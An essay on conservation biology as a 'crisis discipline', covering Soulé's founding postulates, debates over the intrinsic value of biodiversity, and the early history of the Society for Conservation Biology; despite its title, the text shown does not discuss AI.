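# Conservation biology as a mission-driven crisis discipline, and what it can teach AI safety

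## What conservation biology is and why its founders called it a crisis discipline

Conservation biology is the study of how species, natural communities and ecosystems break down when disturbed, most often by people, and of what would sustain them. It takes most of its theory from ecology, genetics and evolutionary biology, and borrows from economics, philosophy and the social sciences when needed. Governments and private organizations bring conservation biologists practical questions, such as where to put a national park and how large to make it, how many bears a region needs for the population to last two centuries, and how an imported fish will affect the native ones. The field is young. Meffe (1997), in *Conservation Biology and the Preservation of Biodiversity*, put its age at 10, 15 or at least 20 years, depending on whether one dates it from a book published in 1986, 1980 or 1970.

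The standard definition of conservation biology comes from Soulé (1985), *What is Conservation Biology?*, an article in the journal *BioScience*, which says the field's goal is "to provide principles and tools for preserving biological diversity". Michael Soulé became the first president of the field's professional society. His definition is unusual because it includes a desired outcome, whereas botany can be defined without taking a view on whether plants should exist. He supported the definition with four value statements and held that ethical norms are a genuine part of any science of this kind.

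The science Soulé set out is largely about the problems of small reserves and small populations. Species that evolved together depend on one another, so the loss of one host plant can eliminate dozens or even hundreds of insect species. In a small reserve, a single fire or epidemic can remove every patch of some habitat at once, which almost never happens in a large one. In a small population, chance has more influence than natural selection. Somewhere below 10 to 30 individuals, the risk of extinction from random variation in births and deaths rises steeply, and inbreeding raises it further. Most reserves are also too small to hold large, rare animals for long without human help. Soulé called these propositions axioms but acknowledged that they rested partly on evidence, partly on theory and partly on intuition.

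### Acting before the facts are in

That frankness about intuition is part of the idea that made the article famous. Soulé called conservation biology a "crisis discipline", meaning a science whose practitioners have to act, or advise others how to act, before they know all the facts. A logging company or a ministry sets the date of a decision, and a biologist who waits for better data before answering in effect lets it go ahead without her. American law had added to the pressure. In the historical chapter of Sodhi and Ehrlich's *Conservation Biology for All* (2010), Curt Meine cites the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which required federal agencies to analyse the environmental effects of their decisions, and the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which gave biologists an unprecedented role in identifying threatened species and planning their recovery.

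Soulé's main example came from Western New Guinea, where logging and resettlement were moving so fast that the Indonesian government set out to create a system of national parks. No biologist had ever visited two of the largest areas that its advisers recommended. The advisers chose them because they thought species found nowhere else probably lived there. Later expeditions confirmed this, but the government had already fixed the park boundaries in 1981, and development around the parks soon ruled out all but minor adjustments. The case is a good example of why conservation biologists may have to act before they have the data. It is weaker evidence that guessing works, since Soulé reported one guess that proved right and none that proved wrong.

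Soulé explained the term "crisis discipline" by writing that conservation biology is to ecology what surgery is to physiology and war is to political science. A surgeon with a bleeding patient can't leave a question open for ten years, as a physiologist can. Soulé didn't develop the comparison with war, but war, unlike surgery, involves an opponent, which suggests that the conservation biologist is on a side.

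Soulé drew a diagram showing cancer biology and conservation biology as neighbouring hubs, each fed by a ring of other disciplines, with a dashed line to show how artificial he thought the border between basic and applied research was. The comparison is apt because a cancer biologist may spend a career on the chemistry of cell division without anyone doubting what the work is for. It is less clear how much Soulé meant by it. In *Revisiting Soule 1985*, an interview Hari Sridhar conducted in 2019 and published in 2021, Soulé said he didn't remember exactly why he had made the comparison, but thought it was because both names start with the letter C.

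The comparison with surgery matters most because it makes acting on intuition sound respectable, but intuition improves through feedback, and conservation biologists get much less of it than surgeons do. Surgeons have usually done the operation before, they find out fairly soon whether the patient lived, and their profession has recorded the results for many thousands of patients. Someone who recommends a park boundary does so once for that place and may never learn whether it was right. Soulé stressed that his crisis discipline was concerned with the long-term viability of whole systems, and one of his figures shows how large a captive population must be to keep 90% of its genetic variation for 200 years. On that timescale, the decision is due this year, but everyone involved will have died before the outcome is known.

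The label stuck nonetheless. According to Discover's *The Future of Conservation*, the biologist E. O. Wilson described the field in 2000 as "a discipline with a deadline" and as the intensive-care ward of ecology. Kareiva and Marvier (2012) wanted to rebuild the field around human well-being as well as nature, but even they kept the phrase, in the heading "Still a crisis discipline but evidence based".

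The term "crisis discipline" often appears alongside an older label. In 1980 Soulé and Bruce Wilcox, introducing a volume of conference papers, described conservation biology as a "mission-driven" discipline, both pure and applied. Their wording may have been "mission-oriented", since Meine's chapter in Sodhi and Ehrlich quotes the line both ways. Meine, Soulé and Noss (2006) titled their history of the field *A Mission-Driven Discipline*. In his 1985 article Soulé wrote of "mission- or crisis-oriented" disciplines, as if the two were the same.

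A field is mission-driven if a desired outcome is part of what defines it, and it is a crisis discipline if its practitioners can't wait for the evidence. A field can be one without the other. A plant breeder who wants higher yields has a mission, but can run the trial again next season. Volcanology has no particular mission, but a volcanologist is working in a crisis discipline when a mayor asks whether to evacuate the town. Conservation biology is both, so critics can say that its researchers want a certain answer and that they give answers too early. Rebutting one of these criticisms doesn't rebut the other. The problem is worst when both apply, because researchers' hopes and fears can influence their conclusions most when the evidence is thin.

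### What the foresters and wildlife managers said

Biologists had been managing wild plants and animals for decades before 1985. According to the textbook chapter *The Scientific Dimension of Conservation*, forestry and fish and wildlife management began in the early twentieth century, when scientists responded to the decline of forests and game. Soulé saw two differences between these fields and conservation biology. First, the older fields mainly served economic ends. A wildlife biologist might revere nature for its own sake, but most of the money had to go to commercial and recreational value for people. Second, the older fields dealt with a few valuable species, such as timber trees, deer, waterfowl and food fishes, which make up a tiny fraction of what lives in a place. Conservation biologists, he thought, cared less about maximum yield and more about whether whole systems would persist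 and keep evolving. He conceded that the second difference was already fading, since some resource agencies were becoming more ecological and many conservation biologists were working on single endangered species.

Meine reports that some of the managers called the new field "old wine in a new bottle", and others found it too theoretical, too reliant on models and too short of data to be useful in practice.

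Gawlik (1992), in *Conservation Biology and the Evolution of a Land Ethic*, argued that neither the name nor the ideas of conservation biology were new. He began with Paul Errington and Frederick Hamerstrom, who in 1937 had described their own profession, wildlife management, as "the new and growing field of conservation biology". Soulé seems to have reached the name independently some forty years later; he told Sridhar that it came to him in the shower. As for the ideas, Aldo Leopold, the forester who became the best-known American writer on conservation, had maintained by 1949 that species of no economic importance were entitled to continue, that ecologists should learn economics and history, and that conservation should protect the community as a whole.

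Gawlik's other evidence was the work of two of Leopold's former students, Frederick Hamerstrom and his wife Frances. In the mid-1930s Frederick joined a programme to keep enough prairie chickens in Wisconsin for hunters to shoot. As the habitat shrank, the aim became to keep the species in the state at all. The plan that the Hamerstroms and a colleague published in 1957 gave equal weight to hunting the birds, watching them and knowing that they were there. It concluded that the birds most lacked cover for nesting and raising broods, and proposed small grassland reserves scattered among the farms, since farmland could meet their other needs. In 1957 Frances also began to study whether harriers, a kind of hawk, mate for life. She found that they don't, and gathered years of data on nests, prey and farming to learn what did govern their mating. Those data let her see that the birds were behaving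 strangely and raising few young while their numbers still looked healthy. She and her colleagues traced the trouble to the pesticide DDT.

All this shows that people worked as conservation biologists do long before the field had a society or a journal. But Gawlik's examples come from one teacher and two of his students, so they don't show whether wildlife management as a profession worked that way. Gawlik also cited evidence that it didn't. A review of the profession's own publications found that it had kept concentrating on economically important species while the public increasingly wanted protection for the rest. He concluded that the new society was filling the gap, which is close to what Soulé had claimed. The managers were right about where the ideas came from, but most of the money and effort had gone where Soulé said it did.

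### Biodiversity, a new word for the goal

In 1985 Soulé still wrote "biological diversity". The short form, "biodiversity", came a year later, when Walter Rosen, a program officer at the National Research Council, was helping to plan the National Forum on BioDiversity. The National Academy of Sciences and the Smithsonian Institution held the forum in Washington in September 1986. Rosen said afterwards that the trick was to "take the 'logical' out of 'biological'", which he admitted was a strange thing to do to a science, though it left room for emotion and spirit. *Conservation Biology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016, revised 2025), tells this story and traces the word's later use. A search of the index Biological Abstracts for 1988 does not find the word as a keyword, but by 2025 more than 200,000 titles in Google Scholar contained it.

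Biodiversity means variation among living things at every level, from the genes within a species to species and whole ecosystems. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar has objected that this covers all of biology, which nobody can conserve. So somebody has to choose what to count. More fieldwork can't settle that choice, and it affects the result even in simple cases. Suppose two meadows each have two plant species, with 500 plants of each species in the first meadow, and 300 of one and 700 of the other in the second. The meadows are equally diverse if we count species. A common alternative is the Shannon index, $H' = -\sum p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of all individuals that belong to species $i$. Dividing it by its highest possible value, $\ln S$ for $S$ species, gives a measure of evenness on which the first meadow scores 1 and the second about 0.88.

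Biologists who use the number of species as a proxy for biodiversity usually can't count all the species, so they estimate the number from soil, rainfall or vegetation. That puts two approximations between what they measure and the biodiversity they want to protect.

### Advocacy, boundary work and the question of trust

A field with a goal eventually has to deal with advocacy, which means publicly supporting a policy or goal rather than reporting findings. A biologist who publishes a count of owls is reporting, but if she then tells a hearing that the logging should stop, she is advocating, and many of her colleagues will wish she hadn't. *Conservation Biologists and the Representation of At-Risk Species*, a study based on 29 interviews, found that most interviewees saw their work as providing information and also believed that other species have value in themselves. Many tried to keep their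 values separate from their work, and some thought they had to hide their values altogether.

The sociologist Gieryn (1983) called this sorting of science from non-science "boundary work". Scientists pick out certain features of science, such as its methods or values, and use them to distinguish their work from non-science. Authority, jobs and research money tend to go to the people inside the boundary. Soulé's article contains a good deal of boundary work. He set conservation biology apart from resource management and animal welfare, and he assured readers that its interest in whole systems was not mysticism. But he also tried to erase the line between pure and applied science. He told Sridhar that applied science had been considered second-rate, and that he wanted to give some credibility to scientists who crossed over into it.

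But the most important distinction for a mission-driven science is between finding out what is true and wanting a particular outcome. Stuart Pimm, a conservation scientist who attended the society's founding meeting in 1985, offers the usual defence in *The Soul(é) of Conservation*. He compares the field to medicine, arguing that nobody doubts the integrity of doctors because they want to prolong lives, and nobody would choose a doctor who didn't care whether the patient lived. This seems a good reply to people who think that caring disqualifies a scientist, but it proves less than Pimm wants. Even well-meaning people who hope that a drug works are inclined to see it working, so medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random and, where they can, keep both doctor and patient from knowing who got which. Conservation biologists can seldom use such safeguards when they study a forest.

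Crisis disciplines face a further difficulty of their own, because their permission to advise on incomplete evidence depends on there being a crisis. How many species are disappearing, and how fast, is a question of fact, and the people best placed to answer it are mostly conservation biologists. Soulé called for an unprecedented response, arguing that the destruction under way threatened to eliminate millions of species "in our lifetimes". He may have been right, but a legislator or a logger who reads that sentence has no easy way to check it and knows that its author wants something done. They have reason to ask whether a science that declares its goal can be trusted about the facts that bear on that goal.

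## The values written into the founding paper

Soulé wrote down what conservation biologists want in his 1985 article, which contains two lists of four postulates each. The functional postulates are his axioms about how nature works: many species in a community evolved in response to one another, many ecological processes falter in systems that are too small or too large, chance outweighs natural selection in small populations, and reserves lose large, rare species without gaining new ones.

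Evidence can count against any of these claims. Soulé discussed the hypothesis that communities are random collections of species, which rivals the claim about evolution. He thought this hypothesis generally lacked support but conceded that the effects of competition between similar species were often absent or hard to demonstrate.

Soulé wrote that the functional postulates suggest rules for action, but they do so only for someone who already has a goal. Species survive better in large reserves than in small ones. A conservation biologist takes this as a reason to enlarge a reserve, while a rancher who wanted to be rid of the wolves could take it as a reason to shrink it. The normative postulates state what conservation biologists want. They are that the diversity of organisms, the complexity of ecosystems and evolution are good, and that the variety of life has intrinsic value, meaning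 worth apart from its use to anyone. Soulé believed that most conservationists and many biologists shared these values.

### Diversity, extinction and the wounded rabbit

Soulé wrote that nobody can test or prove that diversity of organisms is good. People accept the idea or reject it, and if they accept it, it becomes part of their philosophy. He offered some guesses about why people accept it. Humans enjoy variety, which may be one reason American zoos were drawing over 100 million visitors a year and national parks over 200 million. The taste may even be genetic, since for nearly all of the past several million years humans were hunter-gatherers who depended on a wide range of habitats and resources. These guesses could explain why people hold the belief, but they give no reason to think it correct. They are also fairly weak explanations, because many people visit national parks for scenery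 such as canyons rather than for the diversity of organisms.

A corollary is that the untimely extinction of populations and species is bad. "Untimely" excludes natural extinction, which Soulé thought was neutral or even good, since better-adapted lineages replace worse-adapted ones and new species offset the losses. This exception doesn't quite follow from the postulate that variety is good, because losing a species to natural causes this century also reduces variety, and a replacement will take far longer than a century to evolve. The discrepancy seldom matters in practice, because few if any of the hundreds of vertebrate extinctions in the last few centuries were natural. But it suggests that Soulé cared about whether humans caused an extinction as well as how much variety was left.

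Soulé objected to the loss of populations but refused to extend that objection to the deaths of the individual animals in them. He wrote that a biologist who finds an abandoned fledgling or a wounded rabbit sees natural selection at work and knows that rescuing the animal does nothing for the species, except in very small populations, where the rescued animal might breed. He wanted to keep conservation and animal welfare separate, both politically and conceptually. In 2019 he told Sridhar that he felt this perhaps even more strongly. Animal suffering troubled him too, but if he had to rank the two, he would put the survival of biodiversity first, and he expected many people to disagree.

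Vucetich, Bruskotter and Nelson (2015), in *Evaluating whether nature's intrinsic value is an axiom of or anathema to conservation*, ask whether it is fair to kill cowbirds to save warblers, when people are an important reason why cowbirds are so abundant. Cowbirds lay their eggs in warblers' nests, and the warblers raise the young cowbirds to the detriment of their own chicks. Soulé's ranking easily justifies killing the cowbirds if the warbler might go extinct and the cowbird won't. Vucetich and colleagues see a real question of justice, because they hold that each bird has a claim to fair treatment. Soulé also didn't say whether any amount of suffering would be too much to inflict to save one more lineage, which anyone who runs a culling programme has to decide.

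### Cities with more plants than the land they replaced

The postulate that ecological complexity is good extends the value of diversity from organisms to habitats and the processes that connect them. Soulé thought this judgement took some training, because a person who knows about food chains and nutrient cycles can better appreciate what goes on in a tidepool. Training does help people understand what is in the tidepool, but it's less clear that it helps them see that the complexity is good.

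Soulé acknowledged that the postulate expresses a preference for wilderness over gardens, and he tested it on an awkward case. Many cities now have more plant families and tree species than the habitat destroyed to build them, which should be welcome if diversity is good. He argued that the gain may be only apparent, since nobody has counted the soil organisms and microbes, and that the same roses, bougainvilleas and begonias grow in Sydney, Athens, Cape Town and San Diego.

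To illustrate the second part of his reply, suppose that ten cities stand on ten habitats, each with 100 plant species that grew nowhere else, and that gardeners replace them all with the same 300 ornamental species. Each city now has three times as many plant species as before, but the total across the ten has fallen from 1,000 to 300. So someone who cares only about diversity can object to the gardens if they count species across all the cities as well as within each one.

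Suppose that the gardeners had kept a few specimens of every native plant in a botanical garden. No place would have lost a plant species, and every city would be richer in species than before. Soulé would still have preferred the original habitat, but he would need the complexity postulate to justify this, because the loss would be in the relations between the plants, the insects and the soil. He admitted that ecologists, when pressed, can't prove that their preference should be the standard for managing land. Even if someone showed that losing species turns land into desert, it wouldn't follow that deserts are bad. In the end he gave a personal reason, writing that parks and botanical gardens did not meet his need to see "wild and free creatures".

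### Evolution, or why a freezer is not enough

Soulé argued that evolution is good by asking how, if life is good, anyone can stay neutral about the process that made it. He called evolution the machine and life its product. The argument is weak, because a good product doesn't make the process good. Many people exist because a war brought their grandparents together, and they needn't approve of the war. Soulé also said that evolution couldn't proceed without the suffering caused by hunger, disease and predation. His argument depends on another value statement, that life is good, which he assumed but didn't list.

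The postulate still matters because it gives a reason to prefer living populations to frozen cells and embryos. Soulé expected that nearly 2,000 species of large mammals and birds would need artificial care to avoid premature extinction, and that zoos might eventually keep some or most of them as frozen sperm, eggs and embryos. These collections would preserve the diversity of organisms, at least in a sense, but the species in them would not evolve. Soulé held that evolution should continue, in as many undisturbed natural habitats as possible.

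### Valuing a species for its own sake

Soulé called the intrinsic value of biotic diversity the most fundamental of his normative postulates. He wrote that species have a value "neither conferred nor revocable", which comes from their long evolutionary heritage and potential or from the mere fact that they exist. He correctly predicted endless scholarly debate about this.

Part of the trouble is that people mean different things by "intrinsic value." Vucetich and colleagues contrast a hammer, which is valuable for pounding nails, with a child, who may be useful for doing chores but would matter even if he or she could do nothing useful. *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity* (Morrow 2023) separates three conceptions. In the Kantian conception, intrinsic value belongs to persons, or perhaps to all creatures that can feel, and gives them moral standing. In the Moorean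 conception, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, it belongs to states of affairs that are objectively good because of their internal properties alone. A flower's rarity could not add to this kind of value, since it depends on how many other such flowers there are. Morrow doubts that biodiversity has intrinsic value in either of these senses and defends a weak conception, in which a thing has intrinsic value if it has any value beyond its uses and effects.

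Vucetich and colleagues argue that, in practice, granting intrinsic value shifts the burden of proof. People may log a forest that has only use value unless someone gives a compelling reason to stop, but if the forest has intrinsic value, the loggers must give a compelling reason to cut it. Vucetich and colleagues compare this to the difference between a court that presumes guilt and one that presumes innocence.

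In 2007 the conservation biologist Reed Noss wrote that human actions that protect biodiversity are good and that those that destroy or degrade it are bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this rule makes it wrong to exterminate the Ebola virus, which has killed many people, while others would call extermination permissible or even a duty. Denying that a virus is an organism wouldn't settle the matter, because the same question arises for the parasites that cause malaria, which certainly are organisms.

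A better reply is that other things can outweigh intrinsic value. Vucetich and colleagues say that if a bear has intrinsic value, killing it requires a compelling reason but isn't always wrong. Saving people from Ebola is surely a compelling reason. Noss's rule then has to be that destroying biodiversity is bad unless there is a good enough reason, and anyone who accepts this should still count the end of the virus as a small loss. I suspect many people wouldn't feel even a small loss, in which case they don't hold the postulate as Soulé wrote it.

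### The argument, premise by premise

Soulé asserted the postulate without arguing for it, but others have tried to defend it. The essay *Intrinsic Value in Nature* discusses an argument by the philosophers Richard and Val Routley. Anything with instrumental value, such as a tool, is valuable for some further end, so something must be valuable in itself or the chain never stops. This may well be right, but the chain could stop at human happiness, so the argument doesn't show that a beetle has value in itself.

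Vucetich and colleagues have an argument that gets further:

1. Humans have intrinsic value.
2. It would be arbitrary to say that they have it merely for being human, so they must have it because of some trait.
3. An important candidate for that trait is the capacity to flourish, or the related capacity to feel pain.
4. Mammals and birds have that capacity.
5. So mammals and birds have intrinsic value.

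Choosing sensory consciousness as the trait that matters might include octopuses and fruit flies, and choosing an unconscious striving to grow and reproduce would include plants. A follower of Kant can resist by choosing rationality, which excludes nearly everything but humans. The bigger problem is that the argument doesn't yet show that species or diversity matter. A species doesn't feel pain, and a thousand sheep can suffer as much as a thousand animals of different kinds. *Theories of Biodiversity Value* makes the general point that whatever makes individual creatures matter gives no obvious support to the idea that their diversity matters.

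Vucetich and colleagues have two answers. The first is that a species or an ecosystem may be an unusual kind of individual, with traits of its own such as resilience, though they note that some ecologists no longer believe ecosystems have those traits. The second, from Aldo Leopold, is that we expect respect as members of a community and so owe it to the other members, including the species around us. But an ecological community consists of everything that lives in the same place, including tapeworms, and it's hard to see how sharing a place creates that obligation. The argument from traits therefore supports animal welfare, which Soulé set aside, better than it supports the diversity he wanted to defend.

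Morrow avoids the question of traits in the main argument. Morrow argues that society should act as if a belief is true when it is reasonable and many people sincerely hold it. Many people sincerely believe that biodiversity has intrinsic value, so society should act as if it does. The argument depends mostly on whether this belief is reasonable, and Morrow offers two grounds for thinking it is. Valuing the variety of life shows care for nature and is praiseworthy. It is also the safer mistake, since treating a valuable thing as worthless is a serious moral error, while treating a worthless thing as valuable wastes only money and effort.

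The point about safety seems too quick. When a government closes a forest, it can harm the people who farmed or hunted there, and harming them needlessly is also a moral error. Morrow does say that decisions should weigh such effects, and she claims only to shift the burden of proof. Her conclusion is also modest because weak intrinsic value creates no moral standing or direct duties. Justus, Colyvan and colleagues (2009), in *Buying into conservation*, complain of confusion about what intrinsic value is and how it could govern decisions. Morrow clears up much of the confusion about what it is, but someone choosing between two wetlands would still not know which to save.

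### What the biologists themselves believed

The field's leading figures did not all accept the postulate of intrinsic value, which suggests that it isn't an axiom of the field. In *The Value of Biodiversity*, Takacs (1996) reports that the biologists he interviewed "ran the gamut", and the Stanford Encyclopedia reprints some of their answers. David Ehrenfeld believed in intrinsic value but supposed that he couldn't prove it. Paul Ehrlich felt that species must have some value beyond what they mean to us, but said that nobody could defend this scientifically. Jerry Franklin basically agreed, but hadn't given it a lot of thought. Daniel Janzen called the idea a contradiction in terms, since "value" is a human-centred word, and S. J. McNaughton likewise couldn't see how anything could have value unless humans placed it there. David Pimentel objected that the argument doesn't sell very well.

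Some of this disagreement is shallow. Ehrenfeld and Ehrlich said they had no proof, but so did Soulé, and Ehrlich and his wife Anne pointed out elsewhere that science can't prove that humans have a right to exist either. Pimentel was talking about persuasion, and a sound argument can fail to persuade people. Janzen and McNaughton are the serious dissenters, because they thought the postulate made no sense, yet both were prominent conservation biologists.

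By 2019 Soulé had moved towards the dissenters. He told Sridhar that he had doubts about the word "intrinsic", that the value of biotic diversity lay in our way of thinking more than in nature, and that "it's all about human psychology". He no longer thought the postulate very fundamental, though he would keep the other three. He called the difference subtle, and on Morrow's weak conception it is, since people can value a species for its own sake even if all valuing happens in human minds. But he did give up the claim that people neither confer the value nor can revoke it, since a value that depends on how people think may change if their thinking does.

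### Medicine's goal and conservation's

Soulé's friend and mentor, the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, compared conservation biology to AIDS and cancer research, which also take certain goals and values as axioms. In *Values, Advocacy and Conservation Biology*, Odenbaugh (2003) makes the comparison more precise using the philosopher Helen Longino's distinction between constitutive and contextual values. Constitutive values, such as accuracy, are necessary for an activity to be science. Contextual values come from the scientists' own lives and the society around them. Odenbaugh thinks an ethical aim can also be constitutive, as helping the sick is in medicine. The aim of saving species doesn't make conservation biology unscientific, but it doesn't make it scientific either, since the Sierra Club, a campaigning group, has the same aim.

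I think the analogy succeeds on that point but fails on another. Nearly everyone shares medicine's goal, so a doctor never has to argue that health is good. Conservationists can't assume the same agreement about their goal. Most people do value wildlife. An article in The Conversation reports that more than 82% of Ohio residents in one survey and 81% of adults in a national one acknowledged its intrinsic value, with high figures among hunters and non-hunters alike. But people can value wildlife without valuing the diversity of beetles, and belief in intrinsic value is a weak predictor of what they will accept. Vucetich and colleagues asked Ohioans whether it would be acceptable to leave a bear alone after it had wandered near homes, raided a garbage can or broken into houses. The belief made only a small difference to their answers, and no significant difference in the case of the break-ins.

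Conservation also differs from medicine in who bears the burden of an intervention. A patient usually asks for the treatment, can refuse it and benefits from it. A reserve for warblers benefits the birds, but the farmer who loses land to it may never have agreed to the goal. Medicine most resembles conservation where people disagree about medicine's goals, as they do over assisted dying, and few people think a medical degree settles that question.

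### Four postulates or one goal

Conservation biologists could do most of their daily work with an agreed goal and no theory of value. Biologists can use the same model of a shrinking population whether they value the species for itself or for the tourism it brings. Politicians managed with even less agreement in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Environmental Ethics* recounts, the parties acknowledged the intrinsic value of biological diversity in the same sentence as its economic, scientific, recreational and aesthetic values, so they could sign without agreeing on which of these mattered. The Society for Conservation Biology has condensed Soulé's list into one sentence attributing intrinsic value to the diversity of organisms, the complexity of ecological systems and the resilience that evolution creates.

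But "preserve biodiversity" is too vague to be the whole goal. As the examples of the gardens and the freezer show, someone has to specify whether the goal includes complexity and continuing evolution, so those two postulates are best read as clarifications of it. Someone also has to specify how much preservation is enough. Odenbaugh notes that biologists can estimate how long a population will last, but the choice between aiming for 100 years and 1,000 depends on what the public values.

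The intrinsic value postulate differs in that it gives a reason for having the goal. The choice of reason matters when different reasons favour different species. Vucetich and colleagues observe that most rare species do little for human welfare because they are rare. Thomas Lovejoy and two other biologists admitted to Takacs that an ecosystem can lose many species without losing function. A field that protected only what people use would have trouble justifying protection for the Devils Hole pupfish. Kareiva and Marvier, who include human well-being among the aims of conservation, face this problem. Bryan Norton, a philosopher whom Takacs also interviewed, tried to avoid it by dropping unproven axioms and appealing to how contact with nature can change people, who may then want to consume less.

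Odenbaugh himself advises conservation biologists to argue from nature's usefulness alone in journals and policy forums, because nobody disputes the moral premise that human welfare matters. The disputes are about facts, such as how many species an ecosystem can lose before it stops purifying water. I think this is also a reason for caution, because a field that rests its whole case on usefulness has a stake in how those facts turn out. The Ehrlichs, for example, warned that losing perhaps a million species in the Amazon basin could lead to famines that would kill a billion people. Evidence that ecosystems get by without many of their species threatens the mission of a biologist who thinks species matter only because of such dangers, while one who values them anyway can accept it.

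## Building a society, a journal and degree programs

Soulé started recruiting for conservation biology well before he wrote down its values. In 1974, on sabbatical in Australia, he visited Sir Otto Frankel, who suggested they write a book together on genetics and conservation. According to Meine's chapter in Sodhi and Ehrlich, work on that book led Soulé to organize a conference, held at the University of California, San Diego, from 6 to 9 September 1978.

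### From a banquet to a vote

The university's press release, *Michael Soule organized International Conference on Research in Conservation Biology* (1978), announced an invitation-only meeting for which Soulé expected 50 to 70 people. He warned in the release that tropical forests were disappearing at 50 acres a minute, but his two goals for the meeting were about his colleagues' research. He wanted population biologists to see conservation as "an area overdue for the application of existing theory and technology". He also wanted more work on what he called conservation genetics, on which he thought biologists had done surprisingly little.

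A second release, UC San Diego's *Dr. Paul Ehrlich to address First International Conference* (1978), included a tentative programme. The organizers planned one day on ecological principles, one on what happens to species in isolated patches of habitat, and one on captive breeding. Most of the speakers came from universities, but the director of the New York Zoo was to talk about zoos as gene banks, and Thomas Lovejoy of the World Wildlife Fund was to chair a workshop on the smallest population that can survive. Another workshop, titled "Who's going to pay and how?", did not yet have a chair.

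The textbook chapter *The History and Distinctions of Conservation Biology* recounts a speech Soulé gave at a banquet in the San Diego Wild Animal Park, where his doctoral supervisor, Paul Ehrlich, had the keynote slot. Soulé told the academics, zookeepers and wildlife conservationists that extinction rates were probably the highest in 65 million years and that they should join forces. Some of them criticized him for it. Soulé and Bruce Wilcox published the conference proceedings in 1980, which let biologists who had not been invited read and cite the papers.

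The second conference took place at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor in May 1985. Pimm remembers that Soulé phoned to invite him and began by saying that Pimm wouldn't know who he was. Soulé had given up a full-time post at the University of California to enter a Buddhist monastery before returning to academic life. When Pimm asked what conservation was, Soulé told him that Pimm was already doing it, whatever it was.

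During the conference, two committees, chaired by Jared Diamond and Peter Brussard, discussed whether the field needed a society and a journal. According to Soulé's account, reprinted in the Society for Conservation Biology's *History of the Society*, the two chairmen reported on 8 May, and the attendees then approved by acclamation an informal motion to organize a society and asked Soulé to take it from there. The vote is weak evidence that many other biologists wanted a society, because the voters had all chosen to attend a conservation conference. Better evidence came two years later, when more than 200 people attended the society's first annual meeting, at Montana State University in Bozeman from 23 to 26 June 1987.

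### The journal and the Society's growth

One of the Society's first acts was to appoint David Ehrenfeld editor of a new journal, *Conservation Biology*. Ehrenfeld had trained in medicine and physiological ecology and had written an early textbook, *Biological Conservation* (1970). According to the Society's history, the first issue, in May 1987, contained 25 papers from the Ann Arbor conference.

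University departments hire and promote people largely on their publications, so a peer-reviewed journal let young ecologists work on reserve design without giving up an academic career. It also let conservation biologists judge one another's work, which is convenient for a new field but risky, since reviewers who share an author's goal may be slow to question a conclusion that serves it. Ehrenfeld was open about the goal and published letters and editorials about values and advocacy alongside the research. That mixture was still causing trouble in 2012, when the Society fell into a dispute over a later editor.

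The 2004 annual meeting in New York drew over 1,500 people from at least 52 countries. The Society for Conservation Biology's *Annual Report 2004* gives a membership of over 9,000, more than 2,000 of whom had joined that year. Circulation of the journal rose from 7,060 in 2003 to 8,024 in 2004. Its impact factor was 3.3, meaning that other articles cited its recent papers a little over three times each in a year, on average. In July 2005 the society's *SCB Strategic Plan, 2006-2010* again put the membership at over 9,000, across 120 countries. Other publishers had followed with their own journals. In *Relationship between conservation biology and ecology shown through machine reading*, Hintzen, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2020) cite a count of at least 24 journals largely devoted to conservation biology and write that by some measures the field is now larger than ecology.

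The Society's members were concentrated in North America, even though they came from many countries. In 2000 its board approved seven regional sections, six for different parts of the world and one for the sea. In mid-2004 the North American section had 2,980 members, about half of the total across all seven, while the African section had 440 and the Asian section 388. The Society had few members in the regions where most tropical species live.

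In 2004, the Society spent $1.44 million, including $1.14 million on publications and $40,000 on what it called conservation programs. Most of its income, $980,000, came from dues and contributions. A critic could say that it was mainly a publisher for its members. Its defenders would reply that the journal is its contribution to conservation, which is fair if land managers read it. The Society evidently doubted that they did, because in 2000 it had launched a separate magazine to make research accessible to practitioners and policy makers.

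### A code of ethics and a policy office

In August 2004 the members unanimously approved a code of ethics, which over 100 of them had helped to write. Many of its fifteen points, such as those on plagiarism, conflicts of interest and admitting the limits of one's data, would suit any scientific society. Others reflect the field's mission. Members should encourage the use of the precautionary principle in decisions that affect biodiversity (roughly, the rule that uncertainty about harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it). They should also work to ensure that no colleague unjustly loses a job or reputation because of their conservation efforts.

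The code asks members to avoid anything that may compromise "their responsibility to conservation and science", but these two responsibilities can conflict. A biologist who finds that a threatened bird is more common than anyone thought may weaken its legal protection by publishing. The code also tells members to discuss their findings honestly, which implies that she should publish anyway, but it doesn't explicitly say which duty comes first. The Society can do little about a member who withholds such findings, because the code isn't binding. Conservation biologists also don't need a licence to practise, so the Society can't take one away as a medical board can from a doctor.

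The Society for Conservation Biology was slow to set up an office to influence policy. Its board had discussed an executive director or a Washington office for more than a decade before the Society opened an executive office in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2001. In a later report, the Society described "20 years of anxious preparation and debate" before it secured money for a policy office in 2006. The first policy director, John Fitzgerald, started in January 2007 with five subjects, including climate change and scientific integrity in government. By then the Society had also taken over the Smith fellowships for young researchers, and the fellows were testifying to Congress.

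The Society's president from 2011 to 2013, writing for the Endangered Species Coalition, claimed that large majorities of members had supported activism and advocacy throughout its history. If so, the delay is puzzling, though a lack of money may explain part of it, since an organization without a paid director could hardly run a lobbying operation. The regional sections acted sooner. In 2004 the North American section sent Congress comments on a bill to change the rules on critical habitat, and the European section was campaigning over the Białowieża Forest in Poland.

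### Teaching the new conservationists

Universities taught conservation long before the Society existed. Aldo Leopold and Norman Fassett started an undergraduate major at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in the 1940s, and the university says they meant it to train game wardens, ranger naturalists and museum workers. Graduate programs spread in the late 1980s, and private foundations paid for much of the early work. The Mellon Foundation's *Yale University* (1988) records a three-year, $500,000 grant to Yale's forestry school for training and research in ecology and natural resources. The Doris Duke Foundation's *Promoting Conservation Leadership* (1999) lists four-year grants of $245,000 to $625,000 for student fellowships at Cornell, Duke, Michigan, Montana, Wisconsin and Yale.

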